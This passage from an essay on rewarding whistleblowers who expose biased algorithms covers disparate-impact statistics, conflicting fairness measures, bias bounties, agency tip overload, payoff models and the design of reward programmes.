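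Companies may have their own figures but be reluctant to produce more. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates their decisions on whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. The National Law Review article advises employers to continue, but to route the analysis through lawyers so that legal privilege protects it. If employers follow this sensible advice, investigators could still demand the underlying applications, which privilege doesn't normally cover, but they would have to repeat the analysis themselves.

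### Ruling out lawful explanations

Even a z of 5.7 shows only that something other than luck produced the gap. Suppose the employer was filling two kinds of job, and the ten months of applications divide like this:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior sales | 1,050 of 3,000 | 105 of 300 | 35% |
| Senior sales | 150 of 1,000 | 105 of 700 | 15% |
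| Both together | 1,200 of 4,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 30% of men, 21% of women |

Men and women who applied for the same job had the same chance of getting it. Women did worse overall because most of them applied for the senior job, which was harder to get. A recruiter who saw only the totals would have reported, in good faith, a striking disparity that the tool did not cause.

The agency therefore has to compare people who were similar in the ways that lawfully matter, such as the job they applied for and relevant experience. The employer may ask it to compare only people with the same gaps in employment, but most of the disparity in the earlier example would then disappear, because that comparison removes the effect of the disputed rule. Investigators shouldn't accept a factor as an innocent explanation until the employer has shown that it predicts good work.

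Showing that is also difficult. The employer knows how much its salespeople sold, but not what the rejected applicants would have sold. If it hired almost nobody with a long gap in employment, there may be too few people to compare. The uncertainty should count against the employer, because Title VII puts the burden of proof on it at this point. But an agency deciding which cases to bring will prefer one where the answer is clear.

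### Fairness measures that conflict

A vendor may answer the tip by citing a fairness test that its tool passed. The vendor could be telling the truth, since there are several reasonable ways to measure fairness and a tool often can't satisfy all of them.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women would sell well. These shares, 40 and 20 per cent, are the base rates. The tool selects 400 men, of whom 320 would sell well, and 200 women, of whom 160 would.

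The tool treats the sexes equally by two measures. It selects 80 per cent of the good salespeople in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it selects in each group are good. But it gives interviews to 80 of the 600 unsuitable men (13.3 per cent) and 40 of the 800 unsuitable women (5 per cent), so an unsuitable man is more than twice as likely to get one.

The vendor could even this out by selecting about 67 more unsuitable women, but then only 60 per cent of the selected women would sell well, compared with 80 per cent of the men. If it instead selected 400 women to match the number of men, at most half of them could be suitable, because only 200 suitable women applied.

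In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that such conflicts are unavoidable. For a tool that selects people, the reason is a simple identity:

share of unsuitable people selected = b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P × T

Here b is the base rate, P is the share of selected people who are suitable, and T is the share of suitable people whom the tool selects. If P and T are the same for both groups but b differs, the left-hand side must differ too. The only exceptions are a tool that selects no unsuitable people, which real tools can't manage, and one that selects no suitable people, which nobody would want.

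An engineer could therefore report the 13.3 and 5 per cent, the vendor could reply with its matching figures of 80, and both would be correct. The agency has to begin with the measure the law uses, which under Title VII is usually the selection rate. Here the ratio of selection rates is only 0.5. The employer could then use the matching figures to help argue that the tool is justified.

The base rates may be unreliable. If the vendor calculated them from old job offers instead of sales, they could reflect the preferences of past recruiters. The engineer's tip is more useful if she can explain where the rates came from, and much easier to prove if the vendor promised a customer that the tool would meet a particular measure and knew that it didn't.

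### What outsiders can show without an insider

The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup did so by submitting a second application with a different date of birth, without access to the company's code. Researchers use the same method on a larger scale, sending pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, such as whether the name is a man's or a woman's. If employers respond to one version more often, that detail must be responsible, because nothing else varied.

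A single employer is harder to test than a whole industry. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 30 and 21 per cent, a researcher would need to send about 360 applications of each kind, and the employer's recruiters might well notice 720 applications from fictitious salespeople. Outsiders also can't easily run such a test on a lender that checks borrowers' identities, or on a hospital system that scores existing patients.

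The usual test would miss the hiring tool's rule, because two CVs that differed only in the name would have the same gaps in employment and so get the same score. To detect the rule, the researchers would have to vary the gaps. They would need a reason to try that before the many other things they could vary, and a one-sentence tip from an engineer could provide it.

Mandatory audits solve the access problem because the employer gives the auditor its records. New York's annual audit could reveal the gap even if nobody inside had noticed it. However, an auditor is sometimes allowed to use data pooled from several employers, and the average can hide one employer's poor results. The auditor also doesn't have to find out why a ratio is low or whether the tool predicts good work. And the employer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to look too hard for problems.

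Outsiders can do better if they get good data, as Obermeyer and colleagues did from a hospital's records. But even excellent outside research rarely shows what a company knew and when, or whether it rejected a fairer version. Those facts matter most in a fraud case, and the evidence for them is usually in the company's internal email.

### Paying the public to find bias

Software companies have long paid outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws. In 2021 Twitter tried the same approach with bias. Users had complained that its automatic photo cropping tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones. Twitter's own researchers found some disparities, and the company largely stopped using the system. It then published the code and offered prizes of up to $3,500 to people who could demonstrate further harms.

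The winner of Twitter's contest, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and gradually altered them. The system gave higher scores to faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic in images with text. Twitter's published tests had focused on race and sex, so outsiders with different interests found problems that its staff had not reported.

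The Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, studied whether such schemes could work more widely. For *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, Kenway, François and colleagues interviewed people who run security bounties, including the heads of the platform HackerOne, and examined Twitter's experiment as a case study. They found that a few other companies had extended their bounties beyond security. Rockstar Games, for instance, had included errors in the systems that flag players for cheating. But there were no settled standards for running such bounties well.

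The most important warning in the report covered by AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) is that a company could pay someone for proof of bias and then keep it secret. The company whose product is examined typically has a right to keep the results confidential, and the platforms that run bounties depend on these companies for business. The report recommends guaranteeing some public disclosure and giving more protection to researchers who investigate a company without its permission.

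Kenway and colleagues also stress that a report achieves little unless the company has staff who can assess it and make changes. Pay is another problem, since security researchers often get nothing for their work. A bias bounty that rewards only clever code may also put off the people who best understand the harm, such as advisers to rejected benefit claimants.

Newer schemes have moved on to language models. In 2024 the US Defense Department ran a bounty for finding bias in chatbots. The same year, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team behind Twitter's experiment, began a series of bounties. The organisers usually decide which system the public may examine. Twitter opened up one that it had mostly abandoned, but a vendor whose biased hiring tool is profitable has little reason to volunteer it.

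Bounties have a clear advantage over whistleblower rewards because they don't require anyone to have broken the law. The tool that reads two-column CVs as blank pages would suit a bounty well. An outsider could demonstrate the fault in ten minutes, and the vendor could pay her and fix it without admitting wrongdoing. Governments might make bounties more useful by requiring vendors to open certain tools to bounty researchers and letting the researchers publish their findings after a deadline.

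### Can agencies keep up?

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Reading each for half an hour would occupy about 15 full-time staff before any investigation began. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* describes the tips as a mix of detailed whistleblower reports and vague or irrelevant grievances. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says the SEC's enforcement staff is lean and that the agency has disbanded some units.

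Other regulators are under similar pressure. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority received 355 whistleblower reports in the first quarter of 2026, a record and nearly 30 per cent more than in the previous quarter, but closed fewer cases, according to Starling Insights' *UK FCA Faces Rising Whistleblower Caseload* (2026).

Investigating tips about algorithms also takes unusual skills. To test the hiring tool, an agency would need an engineer to rerun it, a statistician to measure the gap, and someone who understands how employers justify their selection methods. The SEC hired technologists and data specialists in fiscal year 2026, but it hired them to investigate securities cases. New York City officials missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found at the same companies, so more tips alone would not have helped them.

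AI makes the sorting harder. In October 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned in *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, published on Schneier on Security, that AI could open a "floodgate of new tips", because it makes tips much easier to write while the SEC still has to check them. They feared that companies would report their competitors in bulk, or submit masses of minor tips about a whole industry to distract the agency from their own misconduct. They thought AI would strengthen the few law firms whose tips the SEC already trusts, though it might also help ordinary people file.

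Something similar has happened with qui tam suits. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) cites Justice Department figures showing that "data miners" have filed nearly half of these suits since 2024. Data miners are outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud, increasingly with AI. One defence lawyer told Bantz that allegations that once would have filled a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations. A former federal prosecutor thought the government was becoming overwhelmed.

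Most of the people Bantz quotes defend companies against these suits, so they have reason to complain about them. But some data miners find real fraud, and the Justice Department evidently thinks the best of their work is useful. In April 2026 it launched an initiative called FOCUS, which invites data miners to explain their methods and show that they are reliable.

Still, an unusual figure can easily mislead. One of the lawyers described a client who received a government subpoena because its data made it an outlier. The government had misread the data, and the investigation appears to have ended after the client explained the data. A reward for reporting biased tools could produce many cases like this. Anyone with a chatbot could collect low ratios from New York's published audits and send an agency a polished complaint about each one. The complaints might cite accurate figures without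 showing why the ratios were low.

The SEC has few ways to discourage such tips. It can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal year 2025. But that rule applies to people who ask for money after a case has succeeded, so someone who sends thousands of useless tips and never claims an award doesn't break it.

Now that chatbots can write tips, good writing is no longer even a rough sign that the sender took some trouble. Agencies would do better to ask for facts that they can check quickly and that only an insider is likely to know, such as the software's version number, the name of the test file or the date of the meeting where a manager rejected a fix. A chatbot can invent these details, but the agency will find out as soon as it requests the records.

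Agencies can also use AI to sort tips, and with volumes like these they probably have to. But software trained on which past tips led to cases may learn to favour tips from well-known law firms about familiar kinds of fraud, and rank a recruiter's note about her interview lists near the bottom. Officials could guard against this by reading a random sample of the lowest-ranked tips.

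## Whether the reward can outweigh the insider's loss

An engineer whose tip passes all these checks may still lose money by sending it. She risks her job and perhaps her career, and she usually earns a reward only if the agency brings a case, wins it and collects.

### A simple payoff model

Let p be the chance that a report leads to a successful action, s the insider's share, F the sanction the government collects, and C what reporting costs her. On average, reporting pays when

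p × s × F > C

The probability p is the product of several chances. If the agency has a 50 per cent chance of taking up the tip, an 80 per cent chance of then winning and a 75 per cent chance of then collecting, p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.30. C includes lost pay, legal bills and the strain on the insider's health and family. She bears most of it whether or not the case succeeds, although she may recover some of the pay under anti-retaliation law.

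All the figures in these three cases are invented:

| Insider | Sanction (F) | Share (s) | Reward if it succeeds | Loss (C) | Chance needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant reporting securities fraud | $10 million | 20% | $2 million | $600,000 | Above 0.30 |
| Engineer reporting the hiring tool | $300,000 | 20% | $60,000 | $600,000 | No chance is high enough |
| Seafarer reporting a false record book | $1 million | 25% | $250,000 | $30,000 | Above 0.12 |

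The engineer would be $540,000 worse off even if she were certain to receive the reward. If her share were 20 per cent, the sanction would have to exceed $3 million for a guaranteed reward to outweigh her loss.

The seafarer can accept much lower odds of a reward than the accountant because he has less pay to lose, not because losing it would hurt him less. The $30,000 he stands to lose is probably more than a year's income. If he never worked at sea again, C would be several times higher, but the reward might still cover it. Salvador Lopez's $550,000 award was about four times what he would have earned in five years on the Aquarosa.

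A loss of $600,000 is a high estimate for the engineer, but not an absurd one. Dey and colleagues estimate a lasting fall in income of around 8.6 per cent. That would cost someone earning $200,000 a year about $344,000 over 20 years, and a year without work would bring the loss to roughly $544,000. The hiring tool's $60,000 reward is far below either figure.

The accountant's position is also worse than the table shows. Suppose she waits five years for her $2 million and the lawyer takes a third. If she values money 5 per cent less for each year she has to wait, the reward is worth only about $1.03 million to her when she decides, and she needs a p of 0.58 instead of 0.30 to break even. Most people would also want better than break-even odds before risking their livelihood.

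### How large should the reward be?

A government that sets rewards must also consider how companies will react. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2015) modelled an employer that decides whether to break the law and an employee who can report it, truthfully or falsely, at some personal loss. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) applied this approach to the American tax and securities programmes.

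The more a company gains from a violation relative to the sanction, the larger the reward should be, so minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones. Suppose breaking the law saves a company $60,000. If the sanction is $10 million, a chance of punishment above 0.6 per cent is enough to deter it. If the sanction is $300,000, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent, and the government needs insiders to be much more willing to report. But a reward set at a fixed percentage of the sanction pays them less for reporting the smaller violation.

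The reward should also rise with the insider's personal loss and with the chance that a true report will fail. Both are likely to be high for the engineer. However, Givati finds that if the personal loss is very high, offering no reward is better. The violation then continues, but society avoids the harm that reporting would do to the insider. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile for the hiring tool depends on how many women it turns away.

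False reports have a similarly uneven effect. Suppose a company that breaks the law has a 40 per cent chance of paying a $300,000 penalty, and a company that obeys has a 10 per cent chance of paying it because of a false report. Obeying saves the company $90,000 on average. If the chance of wrongful punishment rises to 30 per cent, obeying saves only $30,000, and a company that must spend $60,000 to comply will not do so. A larger reward can restore the saving by bringing in more true reports. But past some point it mainly encourages false ones, and Givati concludes that offering no reward is then best.

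When false reports rarely succeed, rewards are more efficient than investigators, because investigating uses up labour while a reward only transfers money. This assumes that the agency can tell true reports from false ones cheaply. It can when the report is about a magic pipe, but checking a report about a hiring tool may take an engineer, a statistician and ten months of records. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* reaches a similar conclusion about the courts. In its model, where retaliation is severe, rewards must be larger and punishment for false reports tougher, and the scheme works only if the courts are accurate enough.

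Beri and Baker add that the reward must be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, have the employee report it and split the profit. So the government cannot make up the engineer's loss by raising her share. Even the whole $300,000 would cover only half of it.

A company might also pay an employee to keep quiet, which Givati considers in an extension of the model. A vendor facing a $300,000 penalty could offer the engineer $100,000 for her silence, well above her $60,000 reward, and still save money. Such a payment could be illegal, but a generous severance package with a confidentiality clause might have much the same effect.

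The engineer may have reasons other than money to report. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (2009), Heyes and Kapur compared three: to clear one's conscience, to benefit society, or to impose a cost on the employer. They used a model without rewards to study how severe penalties should be and how readily a regulator should act on tips. They found that the best policy depends on the motive, and that neither the harshest penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint is generally best, even if pursuit costs nothing.

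An insider's motives could affect how they respond to a severe penalty. An employee with a grudge may be more eager to report if the penalty would ruin the company, while a colleague who wants to help applicants may hesitate if it would put 200 people out of work. Regulators rarely know which motive is behind a tip.

Givati's model assumes an employer that knows it is breaking the law, so the model fits the hiring tool less well if the vendor has not noticed the bias.

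### What discrimination costs the company

The invented $300,000 penalty equals the top federal cap on damages for intentional discrimination by employers. The cap limits the compensatory and punitive damages that each victim can recover, and it rises in steps from $50,000 for employers with 15 to 100 staff to $300,000 for those with more than 500. Congress set these amounts in 1991 and has not raised them for inflation.

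The caps apply to each person, so an employer that deliberately discriminates against many applicants can owe far more. With equal selection rates, the hiring tool would have chosen 100 women instead of 75. If a manager had deliberately marked women down and 25 of them each won the maximum, the employer would owe $7.5 million.

But these damages are not available for disparate impact. If the rule about gaps in employment got into the system by accident, the women could get back pay and an order to change the system. Back pay is what they would have earned in the job minus what they earned elsewhere. Suppose one interview in five leads to a job, so five women lost jobs, and each earned $15,000 a year less for two years. The employer would owe $150,000, and a 20 per cent share would be $30,000.

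New York City's penalty for using an unaudited hiring tool is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so 250 working days of use could lead to at most about $374,000 in penalties. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, and 2,000 such failures could in theory add almost $3 million. But the city has rarely looked for violations, so p is close to zero.

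The European maximum fines are much larger. Once the AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin, a company that breaches them could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for misleading the authorities is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For small companies, the maximum is the lower figure in each pair. Nobody yet knows what a typical fine will be.

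Recent settlements show what companies have actually paid. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle a class action alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included bias in its automated lending decisions. The table compares the engineer's loss of $600,000 (or €600,000) with a 20 per cent share of these amounts. A relator received that share only in the Deloitte and Lockheed cases.

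| Penalty or settlement | Amount | 20% share | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup, age rule in hiring software | $365,000 | $73,000 | None high enough |
| SafeRent, tenant scores | About $2.3 million | About $460,000 | None high enough |
| Earnest, lending | $2.5 million | $500,000 | None high enough |
| AI Act, €15 million maximum | €15 million | €3 million | Above 0.20 |
| Deloitte, workforce goals | $21.5 million | $4.3 million | Above 0.14 |
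| Lockheed Martin, promotion lists | $22 million | $4.4 million | Above 0.14 |

The three American cases about software that judged people all settled for less than $3 million, the point at which a reward would cover the insider's loss even if it were guaranteed. The two settlements above that amount involved federal contracts and the False Claims Act, and neither was about a biased algorithm. A few settlements can't establish what a typical case is worth, but these suggest that the shortfall in the hiring tool example isn't just a result of its invented figures.

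### Money that belongs to the victims

Even these rewards would be possible only if the insider could take a share of the whole payment. iTutorGroup's $365,000 was for the applicants it had rejected. If someone who reported the age rule had received 20 per cent of the payment, the applicants would have lost $73,000 of their compensation.

Some victims might accept giving the engineer a share of their recovery, since without the report they might have got nothing. A lawyer who wins a class action also takes a share of what the victims recover. But victims can choose the lawyer or object to the choice, whereas they never agreed to pay the engineer. The five women would each lose $6,000 of their $30,000 in back pay, and the reward would still fall more than half a million dollars short of the engineer's loss.

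Tax fraud and oil pollution rarely create this conflict, because the money goes to the government. The Justice Department faced it when designing a 2024 pilot programme for reports of corporate crime. The programme pays awards only from forfeited money, only when the net proceeds exceed $1 million, and only after compensating victims. This is fair to victims, but a company that compensates everyone it harmed may leave little for the insider.

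The SEC avoids the problem by paying rewards from a separate fund. The AI Act's fines would also be a suitable source, because they are owed to public authorities rather than to the people a system rejected. For American discrimination cases, a legislature would have to add a civil penalty on top of compensation or find another source of money for rewards.

### Why some people report at a loss

Many whistleblowers report wrongdoing with no prospect of a reward. To find out why, Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. They took the cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. They spent up to three hours on each case reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed.

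At least 26 of the 30 appeared to have a moral motive. At least ten had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive, from either an outside reward or the employer. Money could have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show that money is unimportant when it is on offer.

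Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation from employers or others. (Beri and Baker give ranges where the sources leave some cases unclear.) Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half but helped those of at least 17 per cent. At least 43 per cent feared retaliation, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on what they said. In the payoff model, that doubt corresponds to a low p, which an agency can raise by handling tips well, without paying more for them.

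The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and contains only successful reports. They looked for information about colleagues who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent, but could not include those employees in the sample. The omission matters a lot here because many people who report despite a loss will have strong moral motives, and a reward programme is mainly meant for people without them.

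Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They want the office to pay a large percentage of each sanction, possibly above the SEC's maximum of 30 per cent, because whistleblowers at top AI companies give up unusually lucrative careers and work in a small, close-knit industry. They also want a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face threats, anonymous reporting, good cybersecurity, enough staff to process tips, and advice for people unsure whether they have seen a violation. The office would publicise itself and build trust by showing that it gets results.

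Their proposal on rewards depends on their recommendation that sanctions be high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. The hiring tool's penalty may not be high enough to do that. Without higher sanctions, a reward set at a generous percentage of the penalty helps an engineer at a small software vendor much less than one at a frontier laboratory that faces a huge fine. The proposed advice service would help both, particularly an engineer who knows about the rule on gaps but doesn't know whether it is unlawful.

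### What a successful reward feels like

For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 relators they identified in 17 federal cases against drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. These relators did have a reward to gain, and 22 of the 26 had worked for the company they reported.

Every relator denied that the money had motivated the suit. Eleven cited integrity, the most common reason, and others cited public safety, justice or protecting themselves from blame. People who have received millions of dollars have an obvious reason to describe their motives this way, but only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Others learned of the option when they consulted a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or sued because family or friends encouraged them to.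 Eighteen of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem inside the company.

The 26 relators' cases took 4.9 years on average. Some relators wore recording devices to meetings with colleagues or copied files for investigators, and thirteen had health problems related to stress. Eighteen of the insiders reported pressure from the company, at least eight described devastating financial losses, and only two still worked in the drug industry after the settlement.

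After tax and legal fees, the relators received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most thought this was small compared with the time and damage involved, and the prevailing view was that the payoff "had not been worth the personal cost". One said ruefully that he should have taken the bribe. Still, 22 of the 26 thought what they did was important for ethical, psychological or spiritual reasons.

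These whistleblowers had won, and their median reward was 50 times the engineer's $60,000. Evidently, either their C was much larger than a few years' lost pay or they valued the money less than the model assumes. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right, but they make it hard to believe that $60,000 would compensate anyone in the engineer's position. It could, however, help someone pay her rent during the case if she had already decided to report.

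Moral motives therefore partly make up for a reward that is smaller than the insider's loss. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of a survey of more than 42,000 federal employees, in which moral concerns mattered more to reporting than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards at work. But an engineer has to recognise a wrong before she feels bound to report it, and an accidental harm may provoke less outrage than a fraud.

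### Does payment weaken moral motives?

If insiders report in large part because of conscience, paying them could weaken that motive by making the decision feel like a business calculation. Experimental results differ on how serious this problem is.

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found in a laboratory experiment that rewards made people more likely to report misconduct, as did fines for staying silent and even a plain instruction to report. The instruction costs a government almost nothing, but an insider who obeys it still bears the loss C.

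The laboratory study in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) was closer to working life. Participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the rules to enrich the firm, including its employees, at the public's expense, and an employee could pay to expose the violation. In some versions the employee earned a reward for reporting, and in others members of the public could send smiling or frowning faces to anyone who reported.

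Rewards clearly increased reporting and did not much weaken the wish for approval. Public judgement encouraged reporting when the public knew how the misconduct had harmed them, but discouraged it when they didn't. Rejected applicants usually don't know that the hiring tool harmed them, so the engineer may expect little gratitude. Anonymity would then protect her from public disapproval as well as from her employer.

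A field experiment gives more reason to worry. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some could earn money by reporting an absence. Some heard examples of the penalties their colleagues might face, while others were guaranteed that their answers would not reach the government.

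In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, 15 per cent of people who thought colleagues might be punished reported an absence when there was no payment for reporting, but only 10 per cent did when there was. In the other half of the study, where reports could harm nobody, payment raised reporting from 6 to 12 per cent. People seem to have objected to payment only when a report could hurt a colleague.

With algorithmic harms, this could mean that the engineer might be happy to take money for exposing a sales director who suppressed a test, but not for exposing the teammate who innocently chose the wrong training data. The comparison is loose, though, because the Afghan employees were reporting individual colleagues for missing work and faced nothing like the loss of a career. An agency could reduce the engineer's reluctance by making clear that it penalises companies and won't fine individual engineers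 for honest mistakes.

Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, asked American adults to imagine working for a carmaker whose vehicles illegally emitted harmful gases. Of those who would not report it to the authorities unpaid, 73 per cent said they would report it for $200,000. That is three times the engineer's $60,000 but a third of her assumed loss. People may be braver in a survey than at work, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, the survey suggests that a reward doesn't have to cover all of C to change some people's minds.

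The same survey asked whether rewards would stop people from raising problems inside the company. Among participants who tended to consider other people's welfare, 61.1 per cent would always report internally first, even if that cost them an outside reward, compared with 45.5 per cent of the more self-interested participants.

Larger rewards may do more damage to internal reporting. The model in *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* predicts that, above a certain amount, most employees would skip the internal channel because they would have too much to lose by using it. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes the danger that managers who fear well-paid informants will stop telling their staff about defects. This would be especially harmful at the hiring vendor, where no single employee knows enough as it is.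 Companies could also become choosier about whom they employ. De Mot (2024) argues in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* that awards can discourage hiring, a drawback that earlier work largely overlooked.

Payment probably increases reporting when it is substantial and the target is an organisation. A small reward is a worse idea because it may change how the insider feels about reporting without covering much of the loss.

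### Fixed awards from a public fund

The most direct fix is to stop tying the reward to the size of the penalty. A government could pay a fixed sum from a public fund whenever a tip led to a finding against a company, whether the penalty was $300,000 or $30 million. The reward would not take money from victims or depend on the company's ability to pay.

Using the chances given earlier, the engineer's tip has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a case, and the case has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, so the overall chance of success is 40 per cent. The award would therefore have to exceed $1.5 million to cover an expected loss of $600,000. Ten such awards a year would cost $15 million, plus the cost of hiring people to check tips. A smaller award, perhaps $300,000, would cost a fifth as much and might persuade people whose consciences already troubled them.

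An award larger than the penalty need not invite the collusion that Beri and Baker warn about, as long as the company pays more in penalties and compensation than the award is worth. If a vendor owes a $300,000 penalty and $2 million to rejected applicants, it can't profit by staging a violation to collect $1.5 million. A fund could therefore base the award on the penalty and compensation combined, so that it reflects the harm without reducing what victims receive. The fund should also refuse to pay anyone who planned the violation.

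*Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) describes a discretionary model in which a regulator may reward useful information even if it did not lead to a successful prosecution. This model could reward an insider whose tip prompted a vendor to fix its tool before anyone sued. However, an insider can't rely on a payment that officials are free to refuse. The Clean Air Act's discretionary reward, which depended on an agency's budget, seems to have gone almost unused.

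Taxpayers would bear the cost unless the government charged vendors a levy or pooled penalties from larger cases. A legislature might find it hard to defend a $1.5 million award in a case with a $300,000 penalty, even if the tip had stopped a tool from wrongly rejecting thousands of people.

### The Justice Department's early payments

On 20 October the Justice Department (2026) announced a scheme in which part of the reward does not depend on the final sanction. The Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program pays between $10,000 and $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges over health care fraud or fraud on various government benefits. Recipients can still qualify for a larger reward if the case later leads to a large penalty or forfeiture. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) describes a $25 million programme, which would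 be enough for 833 awards at the maximum.

According to Edward Baker's *The Joker's Wild* (2026), the department pays what it calls an "up-front" award after prosecutors unseal the charges, not when the tip arrives. That is still years earlier than under most programmes, and the insider does not have to worry about whether the offender will be convicted or can pay.

Baker accepts that the delay in other schemes is a hardship, but thinks whistleblowers should be wary of this one. He argues it largely duplicates the False Claims Act and the department's own programme for reports of corporate crime. He also expects it to be less effective and less transparent than existing programmes, and warns that it could further erode the rule of law.

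The overlap is incomplete because the corporate programme pays only when more than $1 million is forfeited, so someone who reports a small fraud gets nothing. Baker replies that the department should concentrate on the largest schemes anyway. But the department's current priorities include hospices, home care and day care, where a worker might earn little more than $30,000 a year. For such a worker, as for the seafarer, a modest reward could cover much of the loss.

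According to Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies*, experts expect the programme to push companies to rush their internal investigations and report to the government before an employee does, which could backfire. Rushing would be a particular problem with a biased tool, because a company that examined only a month of the tool's selections might miss bias that a year's records would show.

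The programme will rarely help an insider who reports algorithmic discrimination, because that is not usually a crime. It might help one who reports software that a clinic uses to invent bills for a public health programme. But $30,000 would do little for the engineer, whose assumed loss is 20 times as large.

Changing when the award is paid would help more than changing its size. If an agency paid a fixed award when it filed a discrimination case, the engineer's payment would depend only on the 50 per cent chance that the agency took up her tip, and the award could fall from $1.5 million to $1.2 million. She would also have money when she was most likely to be out of work. But with an 80 per cent success rate, the government would pay one award in five for a case that later failed. Officials might also hesitate to file a weak but important case if filing it triggered a large payment.

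### A share of labour penalties

California has another way to make small violations worth pursuing. Its Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets a worker sue an employer on the state's behalf for civil penalties over Labor Code violations that affected her and her colleagues. She first notifies the employer and the state's labour agency, which has about two months to decide whether to investigate. If the agency doesn't investigate, she can go to court.

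The usual penalty is $100 for each affected worker in each pay period. If an employer underpaid 200 people over 26 pay periods, the penalty could reach $520,000, on top of the wages it owed them. Since reforms in 2024, workers get 35 per cent of the penalty, up from 25, and the state keeps the other 65. These workers would share $182,000, or $910 each.

The worker who sues keeps only part of the 35 per cent, although a judge may approve an extra payment to her, often several thousand dollars. If she wins, the employer also pays her lawyer's reasonable fees. The act therefore does much more to help workers find lawyers for cases with small individual losses than to make up for a ruined career.

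It would not cover the hiring tool without new legislation. California's main employment discrimination law is not part of the Labor Code. Rejected applicants are not employees, and the vendor's engineer does not work for the company that rejected them. A legislature could, however, borrow the per-person penalty and allow insiders to sue even if the violation did not affect them.

Suppose a state law set a penalty of $100 for each applicant whom a company screened with an unlawfully biased tool. The employer with 2,000 applicants would owe $200,000, and a 10 per cent share would give the engineer only $20,000. But if the vendor had screened 500,000 people across all its customers and was liable for each of them, the penalty would be $50 million and her share $5 million. She would need a p of only 0.12. Because the penalty is separate from compensation, the reward would not reduce what the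 applicants receive. A state law would also avoid the federal dispute over whether relators are officers of the United States.

The same arithmetic can produce large penalties for trivial mistakes. Californian employers complained for years that lawyers used the act to extract large settlements over technical errors on payslips, and business groups put a measure on the 2024 ballot to replace it. They withdrew the measure when the legislature agreed to the reforms, which sharply limit penalties for employers that had taken reasonable steps to comply. A law on hiring tools would need a similar limit. Otherwise, a vendor that forgot one line in a notice to 500,000 applicants could owe as much as one that knowingly kept a rule rejecting women.

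## What happened when insiders reported harmful software

Some insiders have earned millions of dollars by reporting faulty software, mostly where a company had misled the government about the software. None of them reported discrimination. Staff who warned about software that kept people in prison too long, or billed others for debts they did not owe, received no reward.

### Software sold with false assurances

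Brendan Delaney, a software technician for New York City, helped install a medical-records system at the Rikers Island jail. He concluded that it had flaws that could endanger patients, and in 2015 he sued its maker, eClinicalWorks, under the False Claims Act.

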